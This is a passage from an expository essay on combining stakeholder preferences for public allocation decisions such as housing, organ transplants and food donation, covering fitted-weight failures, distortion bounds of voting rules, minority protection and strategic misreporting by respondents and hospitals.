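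Their example translates roughly to housing. Of three applicants, the first scores 2 for local ties and 1 for need, the second scores 1 for both, and the third scores 0 for both. Suppose 60% of stakeholders value both criteria equally, while 40% want to favour newcomers and do not care about need. The majority ranks the applicants first, second, third, and the minority reverses that order. The best-fitting weights are about 0.27 for local ties and 0 for need, even though most stakeholders care about need and none oppose it.

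Ge and colleagues then add a near-copy of each applicant. The third applicant's copy has slightly more need and slightly weaker local ties. The majority prefers the copy to the original because she gains more on need than she loses on ties, and the minority prefers her because of the weaker ties. If the differences are small enough, adding the copies barely changes the fitted weights, so the system ranks the copy below the original even though everyone prefers the copy. This happens because the software fits all the answers at once, and getting a small difference wrong, even one everyone agrees on, lets it fit the large disagreements better.

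A more flexible model does not necessarily solve this. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that the failure can still occur with formulas of any fixed degree and with simple neural networks of any fixed width. They also show that the guarantee holds for weighted sums under idealised conditions, where the comparisons cover every possible trade-off evenly and the gaps between options are all the same size. A survey designer could aim for something similar by spreading questions across different kinds of trade-off.

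Ge and colleagues propose a different rule. It counts how many other options each option beats in majority votes, then ranks the options in that order as far as a weighted sum allows, never placing an option above one that everyone prefers to it. If the majority votes form a consistent ranking that some set of weights can express, the rule also reproduces that ranking. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents another method that violated these two requirements less often than the standard model in tests on simulated and real data.

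If an agency knows who gave which answers, an easier option is to fit a separate model to each person and average the weights, as the heart study did. If every person's weighted sum ranks one applicant above another, the averaged weights do too.

### How much welfare a voting rule can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the cost of relying on comparisons by what they call distortion:

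distortion = highest average utility available / average utility of the rule's choice

They use the logistic model of a wavering respondent, with utilities from 0 to 1, and multiply each difference in utility by a number β. A higher β means fewer mistakes. If β is 5, respondents who value one option 0.2 more than the other pick the option they prefer 73% of the time.

Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person answers only one question and there are many options, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

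(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

With β at 5, this is about 2.5, so the chosen option may provide only about 40% of the best possible average. The proof uses a small group with a lot at stake. Suppose that 9.2% of residents value a policy of reserving accessible flats for wheelchair users at 1 and every other policy at 0. The rest value it at 0 and every other policy at 0.04. The average is 0.092 for the accessible flats and 0.036 for any other policy. But the few who care almost always choose the accessible flats, while everyone else leans only slightly the other way, so every comparison comes out at about 50–50, and the data don't show that one policy is two and a half times as good as the others.

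Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, prove that the Borda count's distortion is at most twice this limit when the number of voters is large. With β at 5, the Borda winner provides at least a fifth of the best average, however many options there are. Random dictatorship, the rule that makes honesty safest, can be very bad at finding a compromise because its worst-case loss grows in proportion to the number of options.

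These are worst cases, and real stakeholders may be easier to satisfy. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested a random dictatorship on people's choices about kidneys and on the Pittsburgh food data. In both, people mostly agreed on the direction of their preferences and differed in how strongly they held them, so the rule lost only a limited share of the achievable welfare. This suggests that an agency should measure disagreement among its own stakeholders before worrying much about the worst case.

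Under the theory, people's mistakes are also evidence of how much they care, so someone who answers carelessly appears to have little at stake. An agency should not rely on this evidence alone, because people waver over kidney choices for several reasons.

### What happens to minorities

In Feffer and colleagues' model of two groups, averaging gives an honest minority less than its share, and a strategic majority wins every dispute if the outcome is stable. The outcome is unstable, meaning neither group can settle on an answer, when the angle between their true weights is too large. The limit is about 155 degrees with a minority of 30% and about 138 degrees with a minority of 40%, where 180 degrees would mean complete opposition. Averaging is therefore least predictable when two groups of similar size disagree about nearly everything.

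Feffer and colleagues argue informally that the members of a group can manipulate the average without conspiring, as long as each person knows the sizes of the groups and where the average is heading.

The model assumes that everyone within a group has identical preferences, which makes the majority unusually powerful. Real groups overlap, and some members of the majority will side with the minority on particular questions. The model is still a useful warning for a city with one large bloc of like-minded residents.

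Using the median makes the minority worse off in this model because the majority wins every dispute, even when both groups are honest. A random dictatorship gives the minority exactly its share of decisions and removes the incentive to lie. Feffer and colleagues report the usual objections that it leaves too much to luck and ignores everyone except the person drawn.

Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest protecting people directly, by maximising average utility provided nobody's falls below a set floor. They prove that this is equivalent to giving extra weight to whoever would otherwise fall below it. In their test on people's preferences about chatbot replies, the floor reduced average welfare, and protecting a few people accounted for most of the reduction. People can also gain by exaggerating how badly a policy would hurt them, so the floor works best where the agency can check the harm.

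### What people in organ allocation have reason to do

*Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* applies these worries to the OPTN's weighting exercises. It predicts that staff of small rural transplant centres will favour sharing organs over longer distances, which would bring them more offers, and that staff of urban centres will favour the opposite. It also predicts that centres will favour whichever survival measure, one-year or five-year, makes their own results look better. These predictions are reasonable, but the paper does not test whether anyone answered the surveys dishonestly.

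There is evidence that hospitals game allocation rules through how they treat and list patients. In 2018 a new heart transplant policy gave higher priority to patients on a balloon pump, a device that helps the heart move blood but can cause bleeding and other complications. The share of patients kept on one until their transplant rose from 7.0% to 24.9%. Some doctors surely had good medical reasons, but medical need probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

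Hospitals also accept slightly more hearts in May, just after a reporting period for their survival statistics closes in April. They may be delaying risky operations so that a bad result has longer to fade, but other explanations are possible. In the same paper, the 2.16% of heart candidates who registered at more than one centre were more likely to get a transplant (80.44% against 73.06%). The rules allow multiple registrations, so this is evidence that people respond to incentives, not that they lie.

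A survey respondent could easily exaggerate her preferences. Suppose a surgeon at a rural centre thinks that urgency and survival each matter three times as much as proximity. AHP would give proximity a weight of 14%. If she says nine times instead, the weight falls to 5%, and her answers still pass the consistency check perfectly. In a survey of 200 people whose weights count equally, her exaggeration would lower the average weight for proximity by less than a twentieth of a percentage point. Forty surgeons doing the same would lower it by 1.8 points, which could matter because a five-point change in the score set off the lung dispute.

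The OPTN could compare the answers of rural and urban centres, but a difference would not prove dishonesty. A rural surgeon may give distance little weight because she has watched patients die far from the nearest donor. An agency can audit the facts that enter a score, such as whether a patient needed a balloon pump, but nobody can verify how much a surgeon cares about proximity. When it collects opinions, the agency therefore has to choose respondents and rules that leave little to gain from lying.

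### Matching the rule to the allocation

Once the agency has decided how much each group counts, the median is a good choice for setting a single number in which respondents have a stake, such as how far a donor organ may travel.

Averaging the weights fitted to each respondent suits an objective with many criteria if the respondents have no personal stake, as with a random sample of citizens. Such respondents have little reason to exaggerate, and the average respects unanimous preferences and gives consistent trade-offs. Averaging would be a poor way to combine answers from candidates or hospitals that compete for the same organs.

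A rule that people could in theory manipulate can be acceptable for frequent, low-stakes decisions, such as where to send a van of donated food. A participant who answers questions months in advance does not know which charities will be competing, so she cannot easily plan a useful lie. The Borda count works well here because it finds options that most people rank fairly high, and a proportional rule can give minorities their share over time. Random dictatorship, which follows one randomly chosen participant's priorities in each decision, might be acceptable for choosing between charities, but few patients would accept it for allocating lungs.

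A city that uses the Borda count to choose among a few whole policies should fix and publish the list before it collects rankings, so nobody can change the winner by adding an option. If only two policies are realistic, a majority vote avoids both impossibility theorems, and the city can protect the losing side with legal limits or a guaranteed minimum that the vote cannot remove.
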